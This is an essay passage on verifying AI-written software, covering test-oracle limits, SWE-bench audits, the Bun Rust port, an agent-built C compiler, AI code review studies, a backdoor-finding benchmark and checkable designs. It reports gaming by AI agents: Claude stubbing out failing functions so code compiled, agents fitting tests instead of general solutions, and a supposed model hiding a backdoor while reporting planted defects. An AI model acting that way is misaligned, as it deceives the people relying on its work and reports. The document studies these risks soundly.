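John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately from the same specification, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

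If the programs' failures had been unrelated, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Although the students hadn't copied from each other, they had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Several of them, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound, but the computer's rounding sometimes changes the answer.

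A second program is a useful oracle, but a weaker one than you'd expect from the number of tests. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that engineers can't multiply two small failure rates to get a tiny combined rate unless they know the failures are unrelated, and proving that would take more testing than anyone could do.

The problem is likely to be worse when one AI model writes both the code and its tests. The two share everything the model has learned, and often the same misreading of the request. Suppose a company asks for a function that counts the days an employee is away:

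```
def days_off(first, last):
    return (last - first).days

assert days_off(date(2026, 6, 1),
                date(2026, 6, 3)) == 2
```

A test can pass on faulty code if the model made the same mistake in both. For example, a model might write a function that counts an employee's days of absence by subtracting the first date from the last. For an absence from Monday 1 June to Wednesday 3 June, the function returns two days, but the employee misses three. The test still passes if the model used the same subtraction to work out the expected answer. It shows that the code does the intended calculation, which is worth knowing, but not that the calculation is the right one. A reviewer who reads nothing else can read the expected answers in the tests and check a few against the company's records.

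### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Developers of coding agents mostly measure them with tests that people wrote. The best-known collection, SWE-bench, uses bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the project's code and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the bug. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests from the human developers' own fix, which the agent can't see.

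In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu checked patches that had passed SWE-bench, which ran only some of each project's tests. They found that 7.8% of these patches failed the project's full set. They also built a tool to search for inputs on which a patch and the human fix behaved differently, and found such inputs for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a defect, since a bug report may allow several behaviours. When they inspected the patches that behaved differently by hand, they judged 28.6% of them to be certainly wrong. They estimated that the weak tests had inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

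The gap is larger when patches are judged by whether a project would accept them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, and published the results in March 2026. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their rejection of some of the original human fixes, which they reviewed without knowing who had written them. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fully fix the problem, and others were just badly written.

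The agents had only one attempt at each patch, while a human contributor would have received comments and tried again. The newest agents dated from late 2025, so the share is probably lower for current models. But there is reason to expect some gap to remain, because the tests checked whether one bug was fixed, while the maintainers were also judging whether they wanted to maintain the code for years.

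### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions.

Many of these tests depended on details that a programmer could only guess. In one case, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the human developer had invented for the fix and that wasn't in the bug report. An agent that solved the problem but gave the function a different name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features that weren't requested in the report.

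The audit covered the suspicious problems, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole set, but it amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. An agent that fixed every bug correctly but never guessed the hidden details would score no higher than about 84%. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test, so passing one of these problems may be worse evidence of skill than failing it.

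For someone deciding whether to accept a program, a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed defect. It can still do damage if an agent has been told to make all the tests pass, because the agent may change correct code to satisfy a faulty test. A failing test is therefore a reason to check both the code and the test.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The Bun port is the largest public example of accepting a program by testing it. Developers use Bun to run JavaScript outside a web browser, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. JavaScript frees memory automatically, and mixing the two approaches led to many mistakes in Bun, such as using memory after the program had freed it. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects most code with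 such mistakes.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Anthropic's Claude translate the whole program in May 2026. He isn't neutral, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Claude model. But he gives many details, including embarrassing ones.

The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner wanted a file-by-file translation as close to the original as possible, so that the team would still recognise the code. He spent about three hours working out rules with Claude for turning Zig patterns into Rust. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, which wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and two others looked for faults in it. None of the code worked at first, and fixing one structural problem revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Eleven days after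 the start, Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year.

The oracle was Bun's existing test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and tests Bun from the outside, so it could also run on the Rust version. On one version of Linux, its 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner made sure that the tests were really running, and merged the port once they all passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them.

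Bun's test suite is a much stronger check than tests an agent writes for its own code. The suite existed before the port and recorded what the earlier program did, so Claude couldn't have built a misunderstanding of the task into it. The question was also unusually narrow, because Sumner only needed to know whether the new Bun behaved like the old one, not whether it was correct.

People read only part of the code. Sumner read the translation rules, watched the agents' output for problems, checked that the reviewing copies of Claude were catching differences, and compared "a lot of the code" with the original. At 200 lines an hour, reading the whole change would have taken one person about 5,000 hours.

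Sumner's monitoring caught one serious problem. When he asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but did nothing. Claude also began to write long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he says both habits stopped within hours.

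### What the tests missed

By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions, which are things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. They had fixed them all. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. Here is a shortened version of one:

```
// Zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
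```

Both lines call a function that adds a file to a list, and both check the number it returns. Zig always makes the call, but Rust leaves out the whole `debug_assert!` line, including the call, when it builds the version for users. In that version, the file never reached the list, and some web pages stopped updating properly while developers were editing them. The debugging version worked fine.

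Sumner argues that anyone who understands the old Zig code also understands the new Rust code, because the lines correspond. The argument is mostly convincing, and matching the lines is a sensible way to keep a machine-written program readable. But these regressions occurred where the lines corresponded perfectly. A reader who knew the Zig version would have been more likely to trust the Rust line, just as a reader who expects `i` to be a position will trust `i != j`.

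Another regression would have been easy to find by reading. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and each block of that list had room for 2,048 entries in the original code but only 64 in the translation. A comment beside the number marked it as temporary. Nobody replaced it, so the limit on file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272. No test used that many names, but some users' projects did, and Bun crashed. Searching the code for such comments could have exposed the error in minutes.

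In a third case, Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte. In a fourth, it displayed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. None of the 1.4 million checks covered these four mistakes, which otherwise have little in common. The checks aren't random samples of what users do, so the rule of 3/n doesn't apply to them. Programmers write tests for situations they have thought of, and many of the checks test nearly the same thing.

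The harshest criticism came from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the same tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should catch those in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He has a stake in this, since Bun was one of the best-known programs written in Zig before it moved to Rust. Sumner says he doesn't blame Zig for the bugs and attributes them to the unusual mix of automatic and manual memory management, while Kelley blames Bun's developers. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, given what Sumner read and what the copies of Claude checked.

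His question is a good one, though, and it has a partial answer. Many of the old bugs were memory errors, which are hard to provoke in a test. The Rust compiler checks the port for these, except in the roughly 4% of the code marked as unsafe because it does things the compiler can't verify. The tests only had to catch changes in behaviour, which they are better at. But they could catch changes only in behaviour that somebody had already tested, so they missed the 19 regressions. The port also carried over mistakes in the logic of the Zig version. One was an off-by-one error in the list of file names, which caused a crash in the Rust version when the list filled up sooner.

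Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics also complained that the team had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. This doesn't contradict Sumner's figures, because somebody can edit a test without skipping or deleting it. Some edits are also fair. For example, one test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. It would be reasonable to use a more deeply nested file, but not to remove the expectation of an error. Anyone who accepts a port because it passes its tests should therefore read every change to those tests, which is far less work than reading the code.

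The port has held up reasonably well in use. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. Prisma, a database company, tested the port on a problem that had affected its own service. A test script's memory use grew past 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds under the Zig version, but stayed below 120 megabytes through 4,096 rounds under the Rust version.

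However, the stable release took much longer than the translation. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, by a disappointed user named Piirainen, collects the announcements. Sumner promised version 1.4 for 7 July and on 17 August was still promising it for "tomorrow". When it came out, the developers had added 1,517 tests from Node.js, the older program whose behaviour Bun tries to match. The next version, Bun 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues, but many of the fixes had nothing to do with the change of language, and a project of this size always has hundreds of open issues.

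Bun's team accepted the port on the basis of tests, which was defensible for a program with this test suite. Nineteen regressions in a million lines is low, although that includes only the ones people had noticed within two months. The team could also release an early version to volunteers and fix the problems they reported, which a hospital replacing the software in its infusion pumps could not do.

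### A compiler tested against another compiler

Three months before the Bun port, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic tried something similar, but without an original program to translate. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as large database programs such as Postgres.

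Carlini didn't supervise the agents as they worked, so he had to rely on tests instead. He warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Compilers suit this approach because there are large public collections of C programs with known results, and real software comes with its own tests.

Compiling the Linux kernel was harder because it is effectively one enormous test. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a compiler that people have been improving since the 1980s, as an oracle. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault had to involve one of the selected files. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

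The project also showed that a program can pass many tests and still fail in ordinary use. Carlini reports that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could already write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't handle any large real program. The new compiler still depends on GCC for a small piece of the kernel that must run in an old 16-bit mode when a PC starts up, and the code it generates runs slowly. Soon after Anthropic published the compiler's code, users found that on some machines it couldn't compile the short "Hello world" program that beginners write, because it couldn't find a standard file.

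Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, read the code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) was impressed overall and compared the code to the work of a strong team of students. But he thought several design choices suggested that the agents had aimed to pass the tests rather than find the general solutions a human designer would look for. Carlini could not have discovered this by testing, because the shortcuts passed the tests.

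Both projects began with an oracle that most software doesn't have. A company that orders a new payroll program has no older version with 60,000 tests and no equivalent of GCC, but it does have last year's payslips. If it keeps them away from the agent and runs the finished program on the same hours and salaries, any difference, even of a cent, will need an explanation. The company can't use the payslips to check how the program will treat a kind of contract that nobody had last year.

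## Using AI systems to read the code

Lattner found the C compiler's shortcuts by reading its code, after the tests had missed them. Few companies can ask someone with his experience to read 100,000 lines, but any company can have an AI system read the code and report back, and many already do. At the firm that told its engineers to double their pull requests, AI was reviewing about 84% of them by April 2026. The person who has to accept a program may then read the report instead of the code.

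How far a person can rely on a model's report about code depends on what the report contains. If a model reports that the postcondition for `has_close_elements` fails on the list [2.0, 2.0], the person can run it on that list and see within seconds whether it fails, so the model's reliability doesn't matter. If the model reports that it found nothing wrong, the person has no input to run. The report would look the same if the code were correct, if the model had overlooked a defect, or if it had noticed one and left it out.

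Reported defects can be hard to confirm too. Some appear only when two events happen at almost the same moment. In other cases, such as the Collatz loop started at 0, the behaviour is easy to reproduce, but the person still has to decide whether it is wrong.

### Complaints about correct code

Checking reports takes time, and models can produce a lot of false ones. In a study published in March 2026, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The models had to judge from a description of the task whether the code did what it should, without running it. Here are GPT-4o's mistakes on the 164 tasks from HumanEval:

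| What GPT-4o had to provide | Correct solutions rejected | Buggy solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 43 (26%) | 4 (2%) |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 120 (73%) | 0 |

When GPT-4o also had to explain its objections and repair the code, it stopped accepting buggy solutions but rejected nearly three quarters of the correct ones. If it judged 1,000 functions, 100 of them wrong, it would reject about 334 when giving only verdicts, including 98 of the wrong ones. With explanations and fixes, it would reject about 759, including all 100 wrong ones. Someone would then have to check about 659 false complaints, up from 236, to catch two more defects.

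The programmers who judged assertions about HumanEval functions also rejected about a quarter of the correct ones, but they accepted half of the incorrect ones. GPT-4o's 2% is far lower, but the programmers were judging assertions rather than solutions, and HumanEval has been public for years, so the model had probably seen correct solutions to these exercises in training. Accuracy also varied between models and task collections. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 22.5% of the buggy programs in QuixBugs, a collection of classic algorithms with small mistakes.

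All five models are now old. Even the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval solutions and 58.5% of those in another collection, MBPP, when it gave only verdicts. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a description can allow several behaviours, and a model may have interpreted it differently from the person who wrote the solution.

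Many of the complaints were too vague to check. In almost half of the 4,190 false rejections that came with a reason, the model broadly claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Jin and Chen suggest making models quote the requirement that the code violates and give a counterexample. A person can check both without following the rest of the explanation.

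An AI system can correctly reject a program but misdiagnose the bug. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval solution, its explanation nearly always described the symptom correctly but identified the right kind of mistake only 59% of the time. GPT-4o also did the grading. A developer who trusts the diagnosis could repair the wrong part of the program.

Jin and Chen also built a filter that uses the model's proposed fixes. It runs the original program and the fix on the tests that came with the task and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The filter overturns the rejection if both programs pass with the same results, since the tests then detect no difference between them, or if the original passes and the fix fails. With the filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 46% to 8.7%, while the share of buggy solutions it accepted rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. The filter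 needs good tests, which a new program may not have. It also can't correct a wrong acceptance, because a model that approves the code doesn't propose a fix to run.

### Adding a second reader

A second model can read the same code to look for defects that the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work, of which ten were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in new sessions, without the conversation that had produced them, and models from other companies also reviewed them.

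In the main comparison, one Claude review of each piece found 56 of the 150 errors and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 57%. Two Claude reviews found only 64. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer of this material, and not because it is a different model, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well. On the 145 errors where Song could compare them, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

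The two models also tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, both would have missed about 54 of the 150, but they both missed 65. Knight and Leveson's students also made mistakes on the same inputs, although they had worked separately. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more closely related among more accurate models, so using better reviewers won't necessarily make their errors more independent.

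Even the same model gives different reviews from one run to the next. Claude found 56 errors in one run, 37 in another and 29 in a third. So if one run reports no errors in a function, another run might still report some.

These are rough figures from a preprint with one author. A program scored the reviews, mainly by comparing line numbers and keywords, and could give credit for a comment that merely pointed to the right line. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, although many of Claude's reviews were in English. On the ten pieces of code, Claude and GPT-5.4 each found fewer than half of the planted errors in an average session. Even if the scoring was somewhat unfair to them, a clean report from one such session would be weak evidence that the code was correct.

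### What people do with the report

A model's report can also influence people who can see the code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people nine real changes to an open-source Python project. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one. For some changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For others, they also saw the reasons for it, and for the rest, they saw the reasons and detailed explanations attached to particular lines.

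| What participants saw | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Followed its recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| With reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| With reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

People followed the recommendation significantly more often when it came with reasons. The detailed explanations may have led some of them to question it, although the drop from 89% to 77% wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. One participant noticed that the model's argument seemed to contradict its recommendation and rejected the recommendation. Another wasn't sure but decided to "kind of trust the AI in the end".

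We can't tell from this whether explanations help people catch bad advice, because every recommendation matched what the project had actually done with the change. Following the AI more often therefore made people more accurate, but they might have followed a wrong recommendation just as readily if it had come with plausible reasons. This is a real possibility, since the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment became more confident after reading incomplete comments.

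On real projects, AI reviewers seem to speed up decisions without improving the review process. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. They divided each project's history into three periods: before AI reviewers, after the first language model began commenting, and after the arrival of the first agent that could look through the project and run tools.

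They also sorted the projects into those that had adopted AI reviewers gradually, those that had moved rapidly to language models, and those that had moved rapidly to agents. Within each group, they compared the three periods by how quickly reviews led to a decision and how often reviews showed warning signs, such as a missing description or more than three rounds of requested changes.

In the gradual group and the group that moved rapidly to agents, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents led to faster decisions than reviews by people alone. But most combinations of people and AI reviewers showed more warning signs, and none was consistently better than people alone on both speed and quality.

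Zhong and colleagues calculate speed as days per thousand changed lines, which favours large changes. A 2,000-line change that takes four days scores two days per thousand lines, while a 100-line change that takes one day scores ten. Agents tended to review larger changes, so part of their apparent speed may come from the formula. The warning signs have problems too. One is a change of more than 500 lines, which isn't the reviewer's fault. Another is the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which is bound to happen if a project has one AI tool review everything. None of the signs measures missed defects, so the study doesn't show that AI reviewers let more of them through.

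### Understanding machine code with a model's help

AI systems could be most useful for reading code that people can hardly read at all. Reverse engineers work out what a program does from its machine code, usually by reading a decompiled version that lacks most of the original names. Human experts are still central to this work when they use language models, but *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) notes that their contribution is hard to isolate.

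Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, compared the same people with and without a language model. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs of 400 to 500 lines and asked them to explain how an attacker could get at a secret file. Each participant could use the model on one of the programs, chosen at random. The researchers scored the explanations out of eight and divided the score by the time taken.

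Novices scored nearly twice as many points per minute with a model as without one, which brought them level with the experts. The experts didn't improve significantly. This is encouraging for non-specialists who have to judge programs, but the scoring may have exaggerated the novices' understanding. Participants got a point for naming each standard algorithm, such as a well-known encryption method, and these points made up three of the eight for one program and two for the other. Models are good at recognising standard algorithms, so a novice could earn some points by repeating the name the model gave.

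The models also helped experts work through several standard algorithms faster, but experts who used them spent longer on two functions written for the study. Reviewers usually need the most help with the unusual parts of a program.

Three participants described a nonexistent memory error in one program, and all three had got the idea from a model. They weren't allowed to run the program, which would have been the simplest way to check. Overall, though, misunderstandings were as common without a model as with one, appearing in ten of 48 explanations in each case.

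People who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but using more names taken directly from a model was not linked to better understanding. Participants also did better when they read a model's summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves. Perhaps choosing a name made them think about the summary, or those who already understood the function found it easier to name. One expert worried that novices with a model would "reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on".

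These participants used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models would probably give them better answers, but a better answer doesn't guarantee that the person understands it.

### Finding backdoors without a person's help

More recent models can operate decompilers by themselves. The company Quesma runs the BinaryAudit benchmark, which tests whether they can find backdoors in machine code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs and then compiled them. An AI agent gets the compiled program and some free analysis tools, and usually has to report the address of the function that contains the backdoor. The team didn't try hard to hide the backdoors and thinks a skilled person could find them relatively easily.

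The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, found one in a web server within five minutes. It traced the server's ability to run system commands to a function called `li_check_debug_header`, which ran whatever command a visitor put in a certain header. The function's name had survived compilation, which made the task easier.

Opus 4.6 failed to report a seven-line backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that gives devices their network addresses. If a device sent a message containing option 224, which the team had made up, dnsmasq ran the contents as a command. The model found the right function and recognized that it ran commands. But dnsmasq also runs scripts for legitimate reasons, so the model treated this as one of those cases without checking where the command came from, and never returned to it. Its final report didn't show that it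 had found the backdoor and dismissed it.

Models also reported backdoors in clean programs 28% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported that anyone who started one server with a certain option could make it run a command of their choice, but the option accepted only a number. A person can test a false report like this by starting the server with that option.

By late November 2026, no later model on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* had found more than 49% of the backdoors. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched that figure, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms. GPT-5.4 found only 18%, even at its highest setting. The record may have stood for nine months because nobody tested the newest models, so this ranking may not reflect what the strongest models could do by then.

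Quesma designed the tasks and reports the scores itself, but it has published the benchmark so that others can repeat the tests. The benchmark has just 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs. Even if all 33 did, a model that raised no false alarms could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as about 9%, by the rule of three (3/n).

At these rates, an alarm is weak evidence of a backdoor if backdoors are rare. Suppose a company uses a model that performs like Gemini 3.1 Pro to scan 100,000 programs, of which 100 have a backdoor. The company gets 49 real alarms and about 17,000 false ones. A clean report is also weak evidence, since it lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,600.

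### When only the machine can read it

Some people might argue that humans don't need to be able to read a program as long as a machine can. This argument has some merit. Patients accept a radiologist's reading of a scan that they couldn't interpret themselves. A model can also read half a million lines without getting tired, and often nobody would read them otherwise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research, people formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but under 30% of those from contributors who ran fleets of agents.

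A patient has reasons to trust a radiologist, who has passed exams, can lose their licence and didn't cause the illness. Someone who relies on a model to read a program needs similar reasons to believe that the model is competent, reports what it finds and doesn't make the same mistakes as the program's author.

Reviewers can measure how well a model finds defects by planting some in copies of the program and counting how many it reports. If it finds all of 20 planted defects, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of defects like those. That estimate doesn't cover subtler defects, or kinds that nobody thought to plant.

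Honesty is harder to measure. A model that deliberately hid a backdoor could send the same report that Opus 4.6 did when it persuaded itself that a backdoor wasn't one. A good score on planted defects wouldn't prove that a model is honest, because it might report those defects and withhold others.

The independence of an AI review is doubtful whenever the same model, or a similar one, wrote the program. A model that miscounted the days in `days_off` could read its own function and find nothing wrong. A different model may help, but Song's results suggest it will still miss many of the same errors.

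A program that only a model can read is at best white-box to the model. The person relying on the model treats both the program and the model as black boxes, and accepts the program because a model with a certain track record found no problems in it. That may be good enough for a script that renames holiday photos, but the person shouldn't record it as understanding the program.

The person can get more from a model by asking for claims small enough to check. For dnsmasq, they could ask for a list of every place where the program runs a command and where the text of that command comes from. One entry should show that the text comes from a message that any device on the network can send, which is clearly alarming even to someone who can't read machine code. The model could still leave that entry out or get it wrong. But an ordinary analysis tool can list the places where a program calls the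 standard functions for running commands, so the person can at least check whether any of those are missing from the model's list.

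## Requiring programs that can be checked

If nobody designed a program to be checked, a reviewer can ask a model where the finished program runs commands. A reviewer can also set conditions before anyone writes the program. Some conditions only require the producer to design the program differently. The most demanding is a mathematical proof that the program is correct, which used to take experts years.

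### Shrinking the part that needs trust

Much of the code in an ordinary voting machine arranges names, buttons and instructions on the screen. A defect there could hide a candidate, so auditors have to read all of it. Pvote, the 460-line program in which Yee and Wagner planted a defect to test their reviewers, omits most of this code because designers prepare every screen image and sound clip before election day, a method called prerendering. *Prerendered User Interfaces for Higher-Assurance Electronic Voting*, by Yee, Wagner and colleagues, proposed the design. Yee's *Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features* adapted it for voters who use headphones or buttons.

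Officials publish a file called the ballot definition, which contains the images, sounds and rules for moving between pages. Pvote only presents what the file contains, responds to the voter as the file specifies, and records the choices. Nobody has to trust the software that produced the file, because anyone can inspect the file and try it on an ordinary computer.

Not counting comments and blank lines, the source code of Diebold's AccuVote TS machine has over 31,000 lines, about 67 times as many as Pvote. Yee's 2007 dissertation, *Building Reliable Voting Machine Software*, claims that prerendering cuts the critical software written specifically for voting by a factor of 10 to 100. That figure doesn't count the Python interpreter or the operating system, which Pvote also needs and which are far larger than Pvote.

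Yee also asked whether prerendering removes complexity or only moves it. Some of it clearly moves into the ballot definition, which Yee describes as a program in its own small language, with Pvote as the interpreter. Virtualisation, the obfuscation technique, has the same structure.

A condition in a ballot definition can test whether the voter has selected a certain option, or whether a contest is full or empty. It can't test the date or the number of earlier voters, which are the kinds of trigger that the malicious voting programs in the contests and student exercises relied on. A malicious ballot definition could still cause a malfunction after an unusual combination of choices, but the same choices would cause it on a citizen's computer at home.

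Yee also designed the format to reduce the work of checking it. Suppose 60 candidates' names occur in four kinds of spoken message, such as "Candidate X has been selected". Recording every message separately would give a reviewer 240 clips to compare. If the file stores each name and each surrounding phrase once, there are 64 clips, and a computer can check that the messages use them consistently, though a person still has to judge whether a message is misleading.

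So prerendering removes some complexity from the trusted program and moves the rest to where more people can examine it. A company ordering a payroll program could similarly ask for the tax rates in a table, with a short program that applies them. An accountant could check the table without knowing Python. But if the agent keeps adding conditions and exceptions, the table becomes a program in a language the accountant doesn't know, and the accountant can no longer easily check it.

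### A slow version beside the fast one

When speed matters, a reviewer can ask for a clear, slow version of the program as well as the fast one. Here are two ways to count the 1s in a number's binary form, for whole numbers from 0 up:

```
def slow(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 0:
        count = count + n % 2
        n = n // 2
    return count

def fast(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 0:
        n = n & (n - 1)
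        count = count + 1
    return count
```

The slow version adds the last binary digit to the count, then drops that digit. The fast version relies on `&`, which compares two numbers digit by digit and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. It's hard to see at a glance how this counts anything.

If the program's only input is a 32-bit number, the reviewer can confirm that it is correct without understanding why it works. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, and a computer that makes ten million comparisons a second can test them all in about seven minutes. The same test would take about 58,000 years for 64-bit numbers, so a proof is better.

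The proof is short. Subtracting 1 from a binary number turns its last 1 into a 0 and any 0s after it into 1s, and leaves the other digits unchanged. For example, 88 is 1011000 and 87 is 1010111. The `&` of the two is 1010000, which is 88 without its last 1. Each pass through the loop therefore removes exactly one 1, so the number of passes is the number of 1s.

A computer can check such arguments too. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept a rewritten program only if Lean accepted a proof that it matched the original on every input. They discarded the rest, though some may have been equivalent, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that two programs differ.

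The fast version can match the slow version and still be wrong, because the company may have wanted something other than the number of 1s. Somebody therefore has to read the slow version and check it against the request, especially if the same agent wrote both.

### Results that carry their own check

Sometimes it is easier to check an answer than to produce it. The program can then check every answer as it runs, which covers inputs that nobody thought to test. Suppose an agent supplies an unreadable function, `mystery_sort`, for sorting lists of numbers. The reviewer can put it inside this one:

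```
def checked_sort(items):
    result = mystery_sort(list(items))
    for i in range(len(result) - 1):
        if not (result[i] <= result[i + 1]):
            raise ValueError("wrong order")
    if Counter(result) != Counter(items):
        raise ValueError("wrong items")
    return result
```

The loop checks that no number is smaller than the one before it. Python's `Counter` then counts how often each number occurs, to confirm that the result is a rearrangement of the input. Both checks are necessary, because a function that always returned an empty list would pass the first, and one that returned its input unsorted would pass the second.

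`list(items)` gives `mystery_sort` a copy of the list. If `mystery_sort` received the original, it could empty that list and return it, and both checks would pass. The order check uses `not` and `<=` because the simpler test `result[i] > result[i + 1]` would miss NaN, the value that contestants used to get fake warheads accepted.

In Python, a malicious `mystery_sort` could also replace `Counter` with a function that makes the check always pass. The reviewer can prevent this by running `mystery_sort` as a separate program that takes a list and returns one. The program would also need to run without access to files or the network, because the checks cover only the result and wouldn't show whether the program had copied the numbers to someone else.

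Some claims about a program's output are harder to check than others. FunSearch found a set of 512 points with no three on a line. Any two points determine the one point that would complete their line, so a computer can confirm that the set is valid by checking that this point is missing from the set for each of the 130,816 pairs. This check doesn't prove that no larger set exists. Similarly, a route planner's output shows that a route reaches its destination, but not that it is the shortest.

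The program also has to do something when a check fails. `checked_sort` could fall back on Python's own sorting function. Stopping with an error message isn't enough for some programs, such as one that steers an aircraft.

### Code that arrives with a proof

`checked_sort` repeats its checks for every list. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way to check a program once, before it runs, by making its producer supply a proof of safety. It works like this:

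1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the data it receives.
2. The producer sends a program in machine code, with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer goes through the machine code and works out a statement that must be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement.

Suppose the program examines network packets, and the policy guarantees that each packet has at least 64 bytes. If the program reads the 13th byte, the statement to prove is that any packet with at least 64 bytes has a 13th, which is easy. If the program reads the 70th byte without checking the packet's length, the statement is false and no valid proof exists. For a loop, the producer must also supply an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass, such as "the position is less than the packet's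 length".

The recipient doesn't need to trust the producer or the network that delivered the program. An attacker who changes the code also changes the statement in step 3, so the old proof will probably no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the altered program still obeys the policy.

In 1996, Necula and Peter Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network data to pass on. Checking the proofs took between one and three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those protected by run-time checks. But a filter that discarded every packet would also have satisfied the policy. The method can show that a program never does some particular harm, which answers the reviewer's second question, whether it can ever do X. It doesn't show whether the program does what somebody wanted.

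### Proving a whole program correct

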